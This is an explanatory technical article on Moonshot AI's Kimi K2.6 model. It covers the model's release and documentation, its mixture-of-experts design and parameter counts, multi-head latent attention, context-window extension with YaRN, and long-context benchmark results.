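# Kimi K2.6: architecture, training and technical documentation

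## What Kimi K2.6 is and which documents describe it

Kimi K2.6 is a large language model that Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released on 20 April 2026. It accepts text, images and video, and produces text. Moonshot offered it on its website, in its app, in its coding assistant Kimi Code and through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). The company also published the weights, the roughly one trillion numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can download K2.6 and run it. This makes K2.6 an "open-weight" model. Moonshot calls it "open source", although the release includes no training data.

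Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.6*, emphasizes programming and work that runs for hours without human intervention. The company claims gains over its previous model in long coding tasks and in background agents that run for days. It also advertises "coding-driven design", which means producing a visual interface by writing the code that renders it, and a larger version of Agent Swarm, in which one instance of the model splits a job among up to 300 sub-agents.

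Sources disagree slightly about K2.6's release date. *Kimi Research*, Moonshot AI's dated index of its publications, lists the model under 20 April. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) reported the release that day, and Caixin's *Moonshot AI Launches New Model With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities* (2026), published on Tuesday 21 April, also dates it to Monday. Lv (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K2.6, Pushing Boundaries in Coding, Multi-Agent Capabilities*, gives 21 April. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* (2026), the page where the chipmaker offers a hosted copy of the model, gives 29 April as the release date both on NVIDIA's own site and on Hugging Face, where Moonshot published the weights. The date for NVIDIA's site may well be right, but the one for Hugging Face is very unlikely to be, because Kili Technology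 (2026) had already quoted layer and expert counts from K2.6's model card in an article current to 22 April.

K2.6 belongs to a series that began on 11 July 2025 with K2, which Moonshot trained on text alone. K2 Thinking followed on 6 November 2025 and could carry a task through hundreds of reasoning steps. K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, added images and video. After K2.6, Moonshot announced K2.7 Code, a model specialized for coding, on 12 June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis's timeline. K3 followed in July, with 2.8 trillion parameters and a new architecture. 程 (2026), in *Kimi突发K2.8*, reported a K2.8 Preview on 11 September, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, covered the October launch of K3.1 Pro, a further-trained K3. The K3.1 Pro weights were out by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*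 (2026).

K2.6 is now an older model, but in *Kimi K2.7 Code* (2026) Moonshot AI still recommended it for writing, analysis and conversation.

### Basic terms

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. K2.6's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of runs. The context window is the longest sequence the model can take into account, about 256,000 tokens for K2.6.

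K2.6 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, lets each position in the sequence draw information from earlier positions. In a computer program, for example, the position where the code calls a function can draw on the function's definition thousands of tokens earlier. The second part, a feed-forward network, transforms the list at each position separately. K2.6 uses a variant of this second part called a "mixture of experts", in which a layer holds many small networks but uses only a few of them for any one token, so only about 32 billion of the model's trillion parameters take part in processing a token.

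Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that the layers apply to those lists, and training sets their values. The architecture is the number of layers, their width and how they connect. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their parameters have different values, and K2.5 and K2.6 may differ only in this way.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of existing material. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it the same way on a much smaller collection of example responses, which it learns to imitate.

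In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers or actions instead of copying example responses. These are scored, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring behaviour more probable. The score can come from software tests, a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or a second language model applying written criteria. SFT and RL together are called post-training.

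A developer can also resume pre-training from a finished set of weights on new data, as Moonshot did for K2.5. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on that model, describes further pre-training of K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data, then supervised fine-tuning on text alone, then reinforcement learning on text and images together.

An agent is a model that acts through software as well as giving answers. K2.6 itself only produces tokens, so it needs a harness, a program that turns some of those tokens into actions. When the model writes a request to run a command, the harness runs it and appends the output to the sequence, and the model continues from there. For one family of coding tests, Moonshot AI used a harness with six tools, including a command line, a file viewer and a tool for replacing text.

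A harness also has to manage the context window, since hours of command output will fill any window. In one of Moonshot's search tests, once the sequence passed a set length, the harness kept only the latest round of tool messages. Choices like these affect scores, so an agent's benchmark result measures the model and the harness together.

K2.6 also has a thinking mode, in which it writes out reasoning before its answer, and an instant mode, in which it doesn't. Moonshot's published scores for K2.6 are all from thinking mode.

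### The documents

Moonshot has published two main documents about K2.6 itself. The announcement contains worked examples, a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of K2.5 and three American competitors (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and footnotes on how the company ran the tests. Some of the evidence comes from Moonshot's internal benchmarks, such as Kimi Code Bench and Kimi Design Bench. The announcement gives no information about the data, method or computing power the company used to train the model.

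The second document is the model card, the page that accompanies the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* (the card and the announcement share a title) has a table of the model's dimensions, the same benchmark scores, and instructions for running it. Three short statements in it matter more than their length suggests:

- K2.6 has the same architecture as K2.5.
- It uses the same method of INT4 quantization as K2 Thinking. (Quantization here means storing weights as 4-bit integers to save memory.)
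- It shares K2 Thinking's design for alternating between reasoning and tool calls.

Each of these refers readers to an older model for details. The most detailed accounts are two technical reports by the Kimi Team, *Kimi K2* (2025), which covers the original text model, and *Kimi K2.5*. For example, *Kimi K2.5* compares three schedules for introducing images during pre-training, with scores for each, and gives the reward formula that the team used to train Agent Swarm.

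The references on NVIDIA's page include a link to the K2.5 paper that is mislabeled "Kimi K2.6 Technical Report". The paper is headed "Technical Report of Kimi K2.5" and dated 2 February 2026, eleven weeks before K2.6 came out. Moonshot AI lists it as K2.5's own paper in that model's card, *Kimi K2.5*, and calls it "the Kimi K2.5 technical report" in a footnote to the K2.6 announcement.

NVIDIA's page is inconsistent with its own label. It marks the size, collection, labelling and properties of K2.6's training data as "Undisclosed", but the linked paper has a table of token counts for each stage of pre-training. Anyone who takes those counts as published figures for K2.6 will be wrong about what Moonshot has disclosed.

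Moonshot appears not to have published a technical report on K2.6. The K2.6 card links to the announcement but to no paper, while the K2.5 card links to a paper and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the card for the next generation, links to a "Full Report". Kili Technology found no dedicated K2.6 report as of 22 April, but that was only two days after the release, so it is weak evidence by itself. SemiAnalysis provides better evidence. Its overview of the K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code family dates from after K3's launch and draws on Moonshot's cards, configuration files, pricing pages and posts, but no K2.6 paper. The technical report published in July, *Kimi K3* (2026), covers a model with a different architecture, and its abstract compares K3 with K2 without mentioning K2.6.

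### What carries over from earlier models, and what is missing

The documentation is spread over several models, so some facts about K2.6 are better supported than others. Moonshot has directly stated K2.6's dimensions, scores and licence. Other facts are inherited details, which Moonshot published about K2, K2 Thinking or K2.5. These apply to K2.6 only because it shares their architecture or because Moonshot says it reused the method. Moonshot has not disclosed the rest.

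Details carried over from K2.5's documentation vary in reliability, but those about architecture are close to certain. The K2.5 report explains that the vision encoder (the part that turns pictures into inputs for the language model) handles video by grouping frames in fours. Moonshot states that K2.6 has the same architecture, so its encoder should do the same. The configuration file of K2.7 Code, which also shares this architecture, supports this inference, since SemiAnalysis found that its model class still has K2.5's name.

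Details about training are less certain. The 15 trillion mixed tokens are part of K2.6's history only if Moonshot started K2.6 from K2.5's weights, or at least from a point late in K2.5's training. The version number, the identical architecture and the twelve weeks between the releases suggest that it did, but Moonshot does not state this in the announcement or the card. Moonshot describes K2.7 Code as "built upon Kimi K2.6", but the closest it comes to such a statement about K2.6 is a remark that the new Agent Swarm builds on K2.5's preview of that feature. It has not said whether it trained the larger swarm with the method in the K2.5 report.

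The main gap in the documentation is the training that turned K2.5 into K2.6. Moonshot has not said whether it did more pre-training, more post-training or both, and it has not disclosed the data, rewards or cost. A newsletter that xskill (2026) reposted the day after the release presumed "more continued pre/posttraining" and noted that the amount was undisclosed. Little more has been made public since.

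K2.6 improved on K2.5 much more in tool use than in answering questions without tools. It scored 50.0 on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, up from 27.8, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam without tools rose only from 30.1 to 34.7. Kili Technology concluded that Moonshot had trained the model for coding and tool use, because the gains were concentrated there. This is plausible, and extra reinforcement learning on agent tasks would produce such a pattern. But further pre-training on code and records of tool use, or better fine-tuning examples, might also produce it, and the scores aren't enough to tell which of these Moonshot did.

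They do make it less likely that the improvement came from the software around the model. For its search and tool tests, Moonshot AI reports using the same system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of the sequence) as in the K2.5 report. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it also kept K2.5's way of clearing the context window. K2.6 scored 83.2 on that test, against 74.9 for K2.5. Some other difference in the tools could account for part of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the changed weights.

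## Mixture of experts: one trillion parameters, 32 billion used per token

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through all the parameters of every layer, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation per token. K2.6 uses a mixture of experts (MoE), which adds parameters without a proportional increase in computation. In 60 of its 61 layers, a router selects eight of 384 small networks, called experts, for each token. An additional shared expert processes every token. The first layer has a single dense network and no router.

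Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as chemistry or Python, despite what the name suggests. The router and the experts learn together during training, and the router selects experts separately for each token in each layer. Having many small experts gives it more possible combinations. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) contrasts this approach with Mixtral, an earlier open-weight model with eight large experts per layer, two of which process each token. That allows 28 possible pairs, compared with about 10¹⁶ possible sets of eight in K2.6.

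The shared expert is meant to learn what is useful for every token, so that the other experts don't each have to learn it. A shared expert is optional, and Li notes that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 128 small experts and no shared one.

### One token through one layer

The routing settings are in K2.6's configuration file, in a Hugging Face copy of Moonshot's repository. The routing procedure is in the model code. A performance-tuned version of K2.5's code on GitCode, a code-sharing site, shows each step and also applies to K2.6.

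A token reaches the MoE part of a layer as a list of 7,168 numbers, x. The router holds a list of the same length, eᵢ, for each expert i. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, which gives a large result when the lists are similar. The sigmoid function σ then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

sᵢ = σ(x · eᵢ)

This gives 384 scores. The router adds a stored correction bᵢ, the bias, to each score and selects the eight experts with the highest totals. It then discards the biases and calculates a weight for each selected expert from the original scores:

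gᵢ = 2.827 × sᵢ / (sum of the eight selected scores)

Each selected expert Eᵢ processes x, as does the shared expert, and the layer adds up the results:

y = E_shared(x) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summing over the eight selected experts

Finally, the model adds y to the list that the token carried into this part of the layer, and the token moves on.

Suppose expert A has a score of 0.60 and a bias of −0.05, while expert B has a score of 0.57 and a bias of 0.01. If only one place is left, B gets it, because its score plus bias is 0.58 and A's is 0.55. B's weight still depends on its original score of 0.57.

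The factor 2.827 is almost exactly the square root of 8. Averaging eight unrelated lists of numbers shrinks their typical size by that factor, so Moonshot probably chose this multiplier to bring the combined output back to about the size of one expert's output.

Each expert is a SwiGLU network with three matrices (tables of numbers). Two of them each turn the 7,168 numbers into a list of 2,048. The expert passes one of these lists through a smooth function that suppresses negative values, then multiplies it by the other list, number by number. The third matrix expands the result back to 7,168 numbers.

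### Load balancing

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. These receive more training and improve, so the router picks them even more often, while the rest learn little. This also wastes hardware, because other chips sit idle until the chip holding a popular expert finishes its work.

The older remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training minimizes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that a strong penalty makes the model perform worse, so the Chinese company DeepSeek relied mainly on the biases. After each training step, its algorithm lowered the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raised the bias of every underloaded one. This redirects tokens without changing how much each selected expert contributes. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

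*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced the method, compared it with the penalty. The busiest expert received 94% more tokens than the average with the penalty and 2.7% more with biases, and the model predicted text slightly better with biases. That comparison used softmax scores, which must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. K2.6 uses sigmoid scores, which are independent of one another. The paper found that sigmoid scoring copes better with imbalance, so it is sensible for K2.6 to combine it with biases.

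K2.6's configuration sets the selection method to "noaux_tc", and the model code creates the biases for that setting. Moonshot therefore very likely trained the biases the way DeepSeek did, although a configuration file can't prove this. The file also lists a penalty strength of 0.001, but this is weak evidence that Moonshot used a penalty, because 0.001 is the default in the DeepSeek code that Moonshot copied.

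The Kimi Team left spare memory during K2's training, partly to avoid crashes from uneven expert loads in the early stages, according to *Kimi K2*. K2's optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, may have made the imbalance worse. It is a variant of Muon, which *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) tested on small models that used the bias method. A measure of imbalance in the first MoE layer was about twice as high with Muon as with AdamW, the more common optimizer. But this effect may not have mattered at all for K2. The larger of the tested models had only 108 million active parameters, about a three-hundredth of K2.6's number, and in the smaller one, halving the learning rate removed most of the effect.

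### Counting the parameters

The dimensions in the configuration file are enough to check the two headline numbers. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048 entries, or about 44.0 million parameters. There are 384 selectable experts in each of 60 layers, which makes 23,040 experts with a total of about 1.015 trillion parameters.

A token uses nine experts per layer, counting the shared one. Over 60 layers this comes to about 23.8 billion parameters. The other nine billion or so are in parts of the model that every token uses:

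| Part of the model | Parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts | 1,014.7 | 21.1 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention, all 61 layers | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Vocabulary tables | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Dense network in the first layer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Routers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **1,026.4** | **32.9** |

The figures are rounded, so the last column doesn't add up exactly. The table leaves out the vision encoder, which has another 0.4 billion parameters.

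The model has two vocabulary tables, each with 163,840 rows of 7,168 numbers. One turns an incoming token into its list of numbers, and the other turns the final list into a score for every possible next token. Looking up an incoming token uses only one row of the first table, so that table can be left out of the active count. Doing so reduces the count to 31.7 billion, and "32 billion" is a fair description whether or not the table is included.

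The dense network in the first layer is 18,432 numbers wide, exactly nine times the width of an expert, so a token needs almost the same amount of feed-forward computation there as in any other layer.

*Kimi K2* gives totals that differ by about 1% for the same text architecture, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active. The report doesn't break these totals down, so the reason for the differences is unclear. The released files support the lower figure for the full count. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, a user's conversion of the weights posted on Hugging Face, takes up 543.6 GiB at an average of 4.549 bits per parameter, which implies 1.027 trillion parameters.

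### Why 384 experts

The Kimi Team defines sparsity as the total number of experts divided by the number active for each token, leaving out the shared expert. For K2 and K2.6 this is 384 / 8 = 48.

The team chose that value after a series of small training runs, described in *Kimi K2*. Every model used eight selected experts and one shared expert per token, which kept the computation per token fixed, while the total number of experts varied to give sparsities of 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64. The team then measured how much training computation each design needed to reach a given validation loss, the model's prediction error on text outside its training data.

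Higher sparsity consistently gave a lower loss for the same computation. According to the report, reaching a validation loss of 1.5 at sparsity 48 took 41% less computation than at sparsity 8 (a factor of 1.69), 28% less than at sparsity 16 (1.39) and 13% less than at sparsity 32 (1.15).

These savings require more memory. A version of K2.6 with sparsity 8 would have 64 experts per layer and about 181 billion parameters. Going from 64 experts to 384 yields the 41% saving but makes the model nearly six times as large. The saving per added expert also falls as sparsity rises. Going from sparsity 8 to 16 and from 16 to 32 each saved about 17%, but the second doubling added twice as many experts. The team stopped at a sparsity of 48, although 64 did better still, because extra experts make the training and serving systems more complex.

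The experiments support the choice reasonably well, but applying their results to K2 requires a large extrapolation. The runs used roughly 10²⁰ to 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate (six operations per active parameter per training token) puts K2's pre-training at about 3 × 10²⁴, thousands of times more. The direction of the effect probably holds at that scale, but the figure of 1.69 may not. The figure also describes the compute needed to train to a given loss, not how quickly or how well K2.6 answers questions.

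### Comparison with DeepSeek-V3 and K3

Moonshot makes no secret of where the layout came from. A notice in the K2.6 repository calls the architecture "DeepSeek-V3-like" and acknowledges copied code. *Kimi K2* lists the differences, and the K2 column below also applies to K2.6:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
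| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Layers with a dense network | 3 | 1 |
| Selectable experts per MoE layer | 256 | 384 |
| Selected per token | 8 | 8 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsity | 32 | 48 |
| Expert grouping | Yes | No |

K2 has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but uses 13% fewer per token. Extra experts account for most of the increase in total size. The reduction per token comes from attention, where K2 has half as many heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation). Using DeepSeek-V3's number of heads would add about 5.2 billion active parameters to K2.6, slightly more than the difference in active parameters between the two models.

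With expert grouping, the router first ranks groups of experts and then selects experts only from the best groups. If each group is on its own set of chips, this limits how many chips must exchange data for each token. K2 dropped this restriction, so its router can choose any eight of the 384 experts for each token.

According to Moonshot AI's model card, K3 is even sparser, with 16 of 896 experts selected per token (a sparsity of 56) and two shared experts, but it has 104 billion active parameters, so each token takes about three times as much compute as in K2.6.

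### Does K2.6 run like a 32-billion-parameter model?

K2.6's computation per token is comparable to that of a dense 32-billion-parameter model, so people often describe it as a trillion-parameter model that runs like one with 32 billion. But "size" can refer to the computation per token, the memory needed to hold the model, or how capable the model is, and the comparison holds only for computation. An analysis by ThakiCloud, a cloud vendor, for example, goes too far when it concludes from this comparison that inference speed no longer depends on storage requirements.

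Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of the 32 billion active parameters, plus attention work that grows with the length of the text. A dense model with a trillion parameters would need about 30 times as much computation.

The model needs enough memory for all one trillion parameters, because the router might pick any expert for the next token and every expert has to be quickly accessible. The deployment guide for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, calls for eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs or about 640 GB of GPU memory in total, even with K2.6's weights in four-bit form. A dense 32-billion-parameter model in the same form would fit on one GPU. Some experts can be kept in slower memory, but this slows the model down.

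When a model is spread over many chips, the chips have to exchange data, which a dense model on a single GPU avoids. One common arrangement, expert parallelism, puts different experts on different chips. In every MoE layer, the system sends each token's numbers to the chips that hold its eight experts, then collects the results. One pass through K2.6's 60 MoE layers therefore takes 120 exchanges, and each lasts until the slowest chip finishes. The commands in the vLLM guide instead split each matrix across the chips, which avoids uneven loads but still requires the chips to exchange results in every layer.

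Running the exchanges while the chips do other calculations can hide much of the delay, and the Kimi Team did this when training K2. Halving the number of attention heads had left less computation to overlap with the exchanges, so the team divided each layer's experts among only 16 GPUs, the smallest workable number. Each GPU held 24 of the layer's experts, and having more experts per GPU also made uneven loads less of a problem.

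The comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model is most misleading when a server processes many users' tokens together. Servers do this because reading the relevant parameters from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, and one read can serve the whole batch. With a dense model, the server reads the same 32 billion parameters for one user or 32, but with K2.6 it reads more than 32 billion once there is more than one user, because different tokens need different experts. If the router chose experts evenly and independently, 32 tokens would need about 188 of the 384 experts in each layer. The server would have to read about 500 billion parameters, roughly 16 times as many as for the dense model, and each of those experts would process only one or two tokens. With 256 tokens, the server would read practically the whole model.

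In practice, the choice of experts is less even than this, so the actual numbers are probably somewhat lower. The problem remains, though, and Li lists reading weights and having too few tokens per expert among the main bottlenecks of very sparse models. K2.6 needs 1,536 tokens in a batch to give each expert an average of 32. A large service can collect that many, but a company running the model for a few dozen employees often can't. Reading a long prompt is easier because the model processes thousands of tokens at once, so every expert receives many of them. Apart from the communication, K2.6 comes closest to running like a 32-billion-parameter model when it reads long prompts.

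Neither the total nor the active parameter count is a good guide to capability. The sparsity experiments show that adding experts improves a model even when the computation per token stays the same, so K2.6 should be better than a dense 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. They don't show how close it comes to a dense trillion-parameter model, because even the least sparse design tested had 64 experts. Capability also depends on training, as K2.6 is exactly the same size as K2.5 but scored nearly twice as high on Toolathlon.

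## Attention and the 256K-token context

K2.6 has a context window of 262,144 tokens, or roughly 200,000 English words, which must hold the prompt, tool outputs, the model's reasoning and its answer. Reasoning alone can fill much of it. For its reasoning benchmarks, Moonshot AI let K2.6 generate up to 98,304 tokens per question, more than a third of the window.

Attention is what makes such a window expensive, because it compares each token with all the tokens before it.

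### Why the key-value cache grows

In ordinary attention, each of a layer's heads turns every token's list of numbers into three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, using the same multiply-and-add operation that the router uses to score experts. The softmax function converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights, so the tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most.

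A token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change. The software stores them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recomputing them at every step. Each new token adds a key and a value for every head in every layer, and the hardware has to read the whole cache to produce the next token. A long conversation therefore takes up more memory and slows the model down.

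Suppose K2.6 used ordinary attention with its present 64 heads and head sizes. Each key would have 192 numbers and each value 128, which makes 20,480 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, the cache for one full window would be:

20,480 × 2 bytes × 61 layers × 262,144 tokens ≈ 655 GB

That is slightly more than the roughly 640 GB of GPU memory that vLLM's deployment guide specifies for running the entire model, and it would serve only one conversation.

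### Multi-head latent attention

K2.6 avoids this with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek developed. MLA stores one short list of numbers per token, and all 64 heads derive their keys and values from it. With the sizes in the configuration file on Hugging Face, a layer works as follows:

1. A matrix compresses the token's 7,168 numbers, x, into a latent vector c of 512 numbers.
2. Another matrix turns x into 64 numbers, which the model then adjusts according to the token's position. The result, r, is the position component, and all the heads share it.
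3. The software stores c and r in the cache, 576 numbers in all.
4. Each head h has two matrices of its own, Kₕ and Vₕ, which reconstruct a key and a value of 128 numbers each from the latent vector: kₕ = Kₕc and vₕ = Vₕc.
5. The current token's query also has two parts for each head: qₕ, with 128 numbers, for content and pₕ, with 64, for position. The head compares each part with its counterpart and adds the results: score = (qₕ · kₕ + pₕ · r) / √192.
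6. Softmax and averaging proceed as in ordinary attention, and a final matrix merges the results of the 64 heads into one list of 7,168 numbers.

Compressing 7,168 numbers into 512 loses some information. But training adjusts the compressing and reconstructing matrices together, so the latent vector comes to hold the information the attention heads use.

The cache for a full window shrinks to:

576 × 2 bytes × 61 layers × 262,144 tokens ≈ 18.4 GB

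This is 36 times smaller than in the calculation above, but few developers would build a long-context model with ordinary attention today. Many open-weight models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Against a typical version of that design, MLA's advantage is about 3.6 times:

| Design, with 61 layers | Numbers per token and layer | Cache for 262,144 tokens |
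|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 64 heads, 192-number keys | 20,480 | 655 GB |
| Ordinary attention, 64 heads, 128-number keys | 16,384 | 524 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 shared sets | 2,048 | 65 GB |
| MLA in K2.6 | 576 | 18.4 GB |

Reconstructing the keys and values of 262,144 tokens for each new token would be slow. Serving software can skip this step because qₕ · (Kₕc) equals (Kₕᵀqₕ) · c. A head can convert its query into 512 numbers once and compare it directly with every stored latent vector. It can likewise average the latent vectors and then apply Vₕ once. This requires more arithmetic, since each comparison involves 576 numbers instead of 192, but it is usually worthwhile because reading memory tends to be the bottleneck when a model generates text.

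This shortcut is also why the position component is separate. If the model applied the position adjustment to the reconstructed keys, a different adjustment would come between Kₕ and the query for every stored token, so the head could no longer convert its query once and reuse it. Because position is kept in its own 64 numbers, the reconstructed keys need no adjustment.

Sharing one record among all the heads makes the cache harder to split across GPUs. With ordinary attention, a server can give each of eight GPUs an eighth of the heads and an eighth of the cache. With MLA, every head needs the same 576 numbers, so splitting the heads this way puts a full copy of the cache on each GPU, or about 147 GB across the eight GPUs for a full window. Operators can avoid the copies by assigning whole conversations to different GPUs.

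### Why 64 heads

DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads, about twice its number of layers. According to *Kimi K2*, DeepSeek chose that ratio to make better use of memory bandwidth. To test whether the extra heads were worth having, the Kimi Team compared small models that had as many heads as layers with models that had twice as many. It trained both kinds on equal numbers of tokens, with computing budgets from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Doubling the heads lowered the validation loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%.

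With 384 experts and a sequence of 128K tokens, going from 64 attention heads to 128 would increase the computation for inference (running the finished model) by 83%. The team judged that the small gain did not justify the extra computation, particularly for agents, which often work with long contexts.

The 83% figure also suggests that attention makes up about 83% of K2's computation at 128K tokens, since doubling one part of a calculation adds 83% to the total only if that part was already 83% of it. Everything else, including nearly all the work of the experts, accounts for the remaining 17% or so.

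Having fewer heads doesn't make the cache any smaller, since all the heads read the same latent vector. The saving is in computation alone.

The experiment's weakness as a basis for a long-context model is that it measures validation loss, which is an average over all predicted tokens, and most of them depend mainly on nearby text. Extra heads might help more when a model has to find several facts scattered through a long document, but this would barely change the average. Halving the number of heads is clearly worthwhile for the compute it saves, but its effect on long-context quality is less certain.

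### From 4K tokens to 256K

Moonshot did most of the pre-training of K2 and K2.5 on sequences of 4,096 tokens. To extend the window to 64 times that length, Moonshot changed how the model represents position, then trained it on longer sequences.

K2.6 encodes a token's position by rotating the 64 numbers of the position component in 32 pairs. It treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a head compares a rotated query with a rotated key, the result depends on the difference between their angles, which reflects the distance between the two tokens. Each pair rotates at its own speed. With K2.6's settings, the fastest completes a circle about every six tokens and the slowest about every 224,000. The faster pairs help the model distinguish neighbouring tokens, and the slower ones help it distinguish nearby tokens from distant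 ones.

This causes problems beyond the training length. Over 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns less than 2% of a circle. At a distance of 200,000 tokens, it would turn most of the way round, to angles that never occurred in training, where the model's behaviour would be unpredictable.

YaRN, a method from 2023, deals with this by slowing some of the pairs down. K2.6's configuration file sets the scaling factor to 64, and the treatment depends on how far a pair turns in 4,096 tokens:

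- Pairs that complete less than one circle rotate 64 times more slowly. At token 262,144 they reach the angle that they used to reach at token 4,096, so they stay within the familiar range.
- Pairs that complete more than 32 circles keep their speed. They passed through every angle many times in training, and slowing them would blur the order of neighbouring tokens.
- Pairs in between slow down partly, by an amount that changes gradually from one pair to the next.

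By these thresholds, 12 of K2.6's 32 pairs slow down fully, 9 keep their speed and 11 fall in between. YaRN also multiplies the attention scores before the softmax, by about 2 in K2.6. A longer text spreads the attention weight over more tokens, and without this correction the head's average would become too diffuse.

Rescaling works much better with some training at the new length. For K2, the team trained on 60 billion tokens in sequences of 32K and then used YaRN to reach 128K. K2.5's long-context stage used far more tokens. *Kimi K2.5* lists its sequence lengths as "32768→262144" and its token counts as "500B→200B", which probably means about 500 billion tokens at 32K and 200 billion at 262K. The 200 billion tokens would be enough for about 760,000 full-length sequences. The data included long documents, long videos and long chains of reasoning.

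K2.6 inherited these counts. Its context window is the same size as K2.5's, and a converted copy of K2.5 on Hugging Face has the same YaRN settings.

### How well the model uses a long context

The model can process up to 262,144 tokens, but it may still overlook or confuse information in a long text, and only testing can show how often this happens.

Moonshot tested K2.5 on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and reported a score of 61.0. In the company's own runs of competing models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.2, Claude Opus 4.5 64.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 59.8 and GPT-5.2 54.5, which put K2.5 third of the five. Moonshot cut the inputs to about 128K tokens, so the test used only about half of the 256K window.

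The results table for K2.6 has no LongBench score. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) checked the main results tables of K2.6 and three other Chinese models for seven families of long-context benchmarks and found none in any of them. The closest benchmark in K2.6's table is DeepSearchQA, a research test. Moonshot ran it without trimming the context and counted every task that overflowed the window as a failure. K2.6 answered 83.0% correctly, up from 77.1% for K2.5. That result depends on search skill as much as on handling long texts.

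A comparison by the South Korean telecoms company SKT is more favourable to K2.6. SKT tested eight models for its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and K2.6 had the highest score, 69.7, on AA-LCR, which asks questions that require reasoning across about 100,000 tokens of documents. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 68.7, and SKT's own A.X K2, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, scored 66.0. The differences are small, but SKT had no reason to favour K2.6, and the result makes it at least competitive with other open-weight models at this length.

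Zhang and colleagues found that K2.6 was less accurate on a mathematics problem in the middle of a long prompt than at the end when the rest of the prompt contained other problems without answers. They tested 50 school-level problems in each condition, with prompts of 8K, 32K and 64K tokens. At 8K, K2.6's score fell from 98% at the end to 78% in the middle, while K2.5's fell from 94% to 40%. The four newer models in the study, including K2.6, lost between 16 and 56 points with this filler across the three lengths. When the other problems included worked solutions, K2.6 scored between 94% and 98% in both positions at all three lengths.

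The failure occurs at 8K tokens, about 3% of K2.6's window, so length can't be the main cause. Instead, the models seem to confuse the target problem with the filler problems. Among the five older models in the study, including K2.5, 76% of the wrong answers given when the target problem was in the middle matched the answer to a filler problem. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought K2.6 back to 98%. When giving K2.6 a long document full of questions or instructions, it therefore makes sense to put the actual request last.

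None of these tests goes much beyond 128K tokens, so they don't measure how well K2.6 uses the upper half of its window. The model was trained at 262K, so it can probably make some use of that range.

### What agents do when the window fills

When an agent's work exceeds the context window, the simplest policy is to stop and count the task as failed, which was the default in K2.5's agent tests. *Kimi K2.5* also describes two ways Moonshot's harness can free up space in the window.

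Once the sequence passes a set length, "Hide tool result" keeps only the latest round of tool messages, but leaves the model's earlier reasoning in full. This works well if the model noted what mattered in each web page, because tool output usually takes up much more space than the notes on it. The model loses any detail it didn't note unless it opens the page again. Moonshot used this method for K2.6 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and on WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web.

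"Discard all", which Moonshot took from DeepSeek, is cruder. Once the sequence passes the limit, the harness deletes the entire history and the agent starts again from the question. This raised K2.5's score on BrowseComp from 60.6 to 74.9. When the goal is a single obscure fact, a fresh start gives the agent another chance to find a better line of search, and losing the notes from a failed attempt does little harm. It would do more harm in a long programming task, since the agent would lose the record of why it had made its earlier changes. Agent Swarm instead divides the work among sub-agents, each with its own context window.

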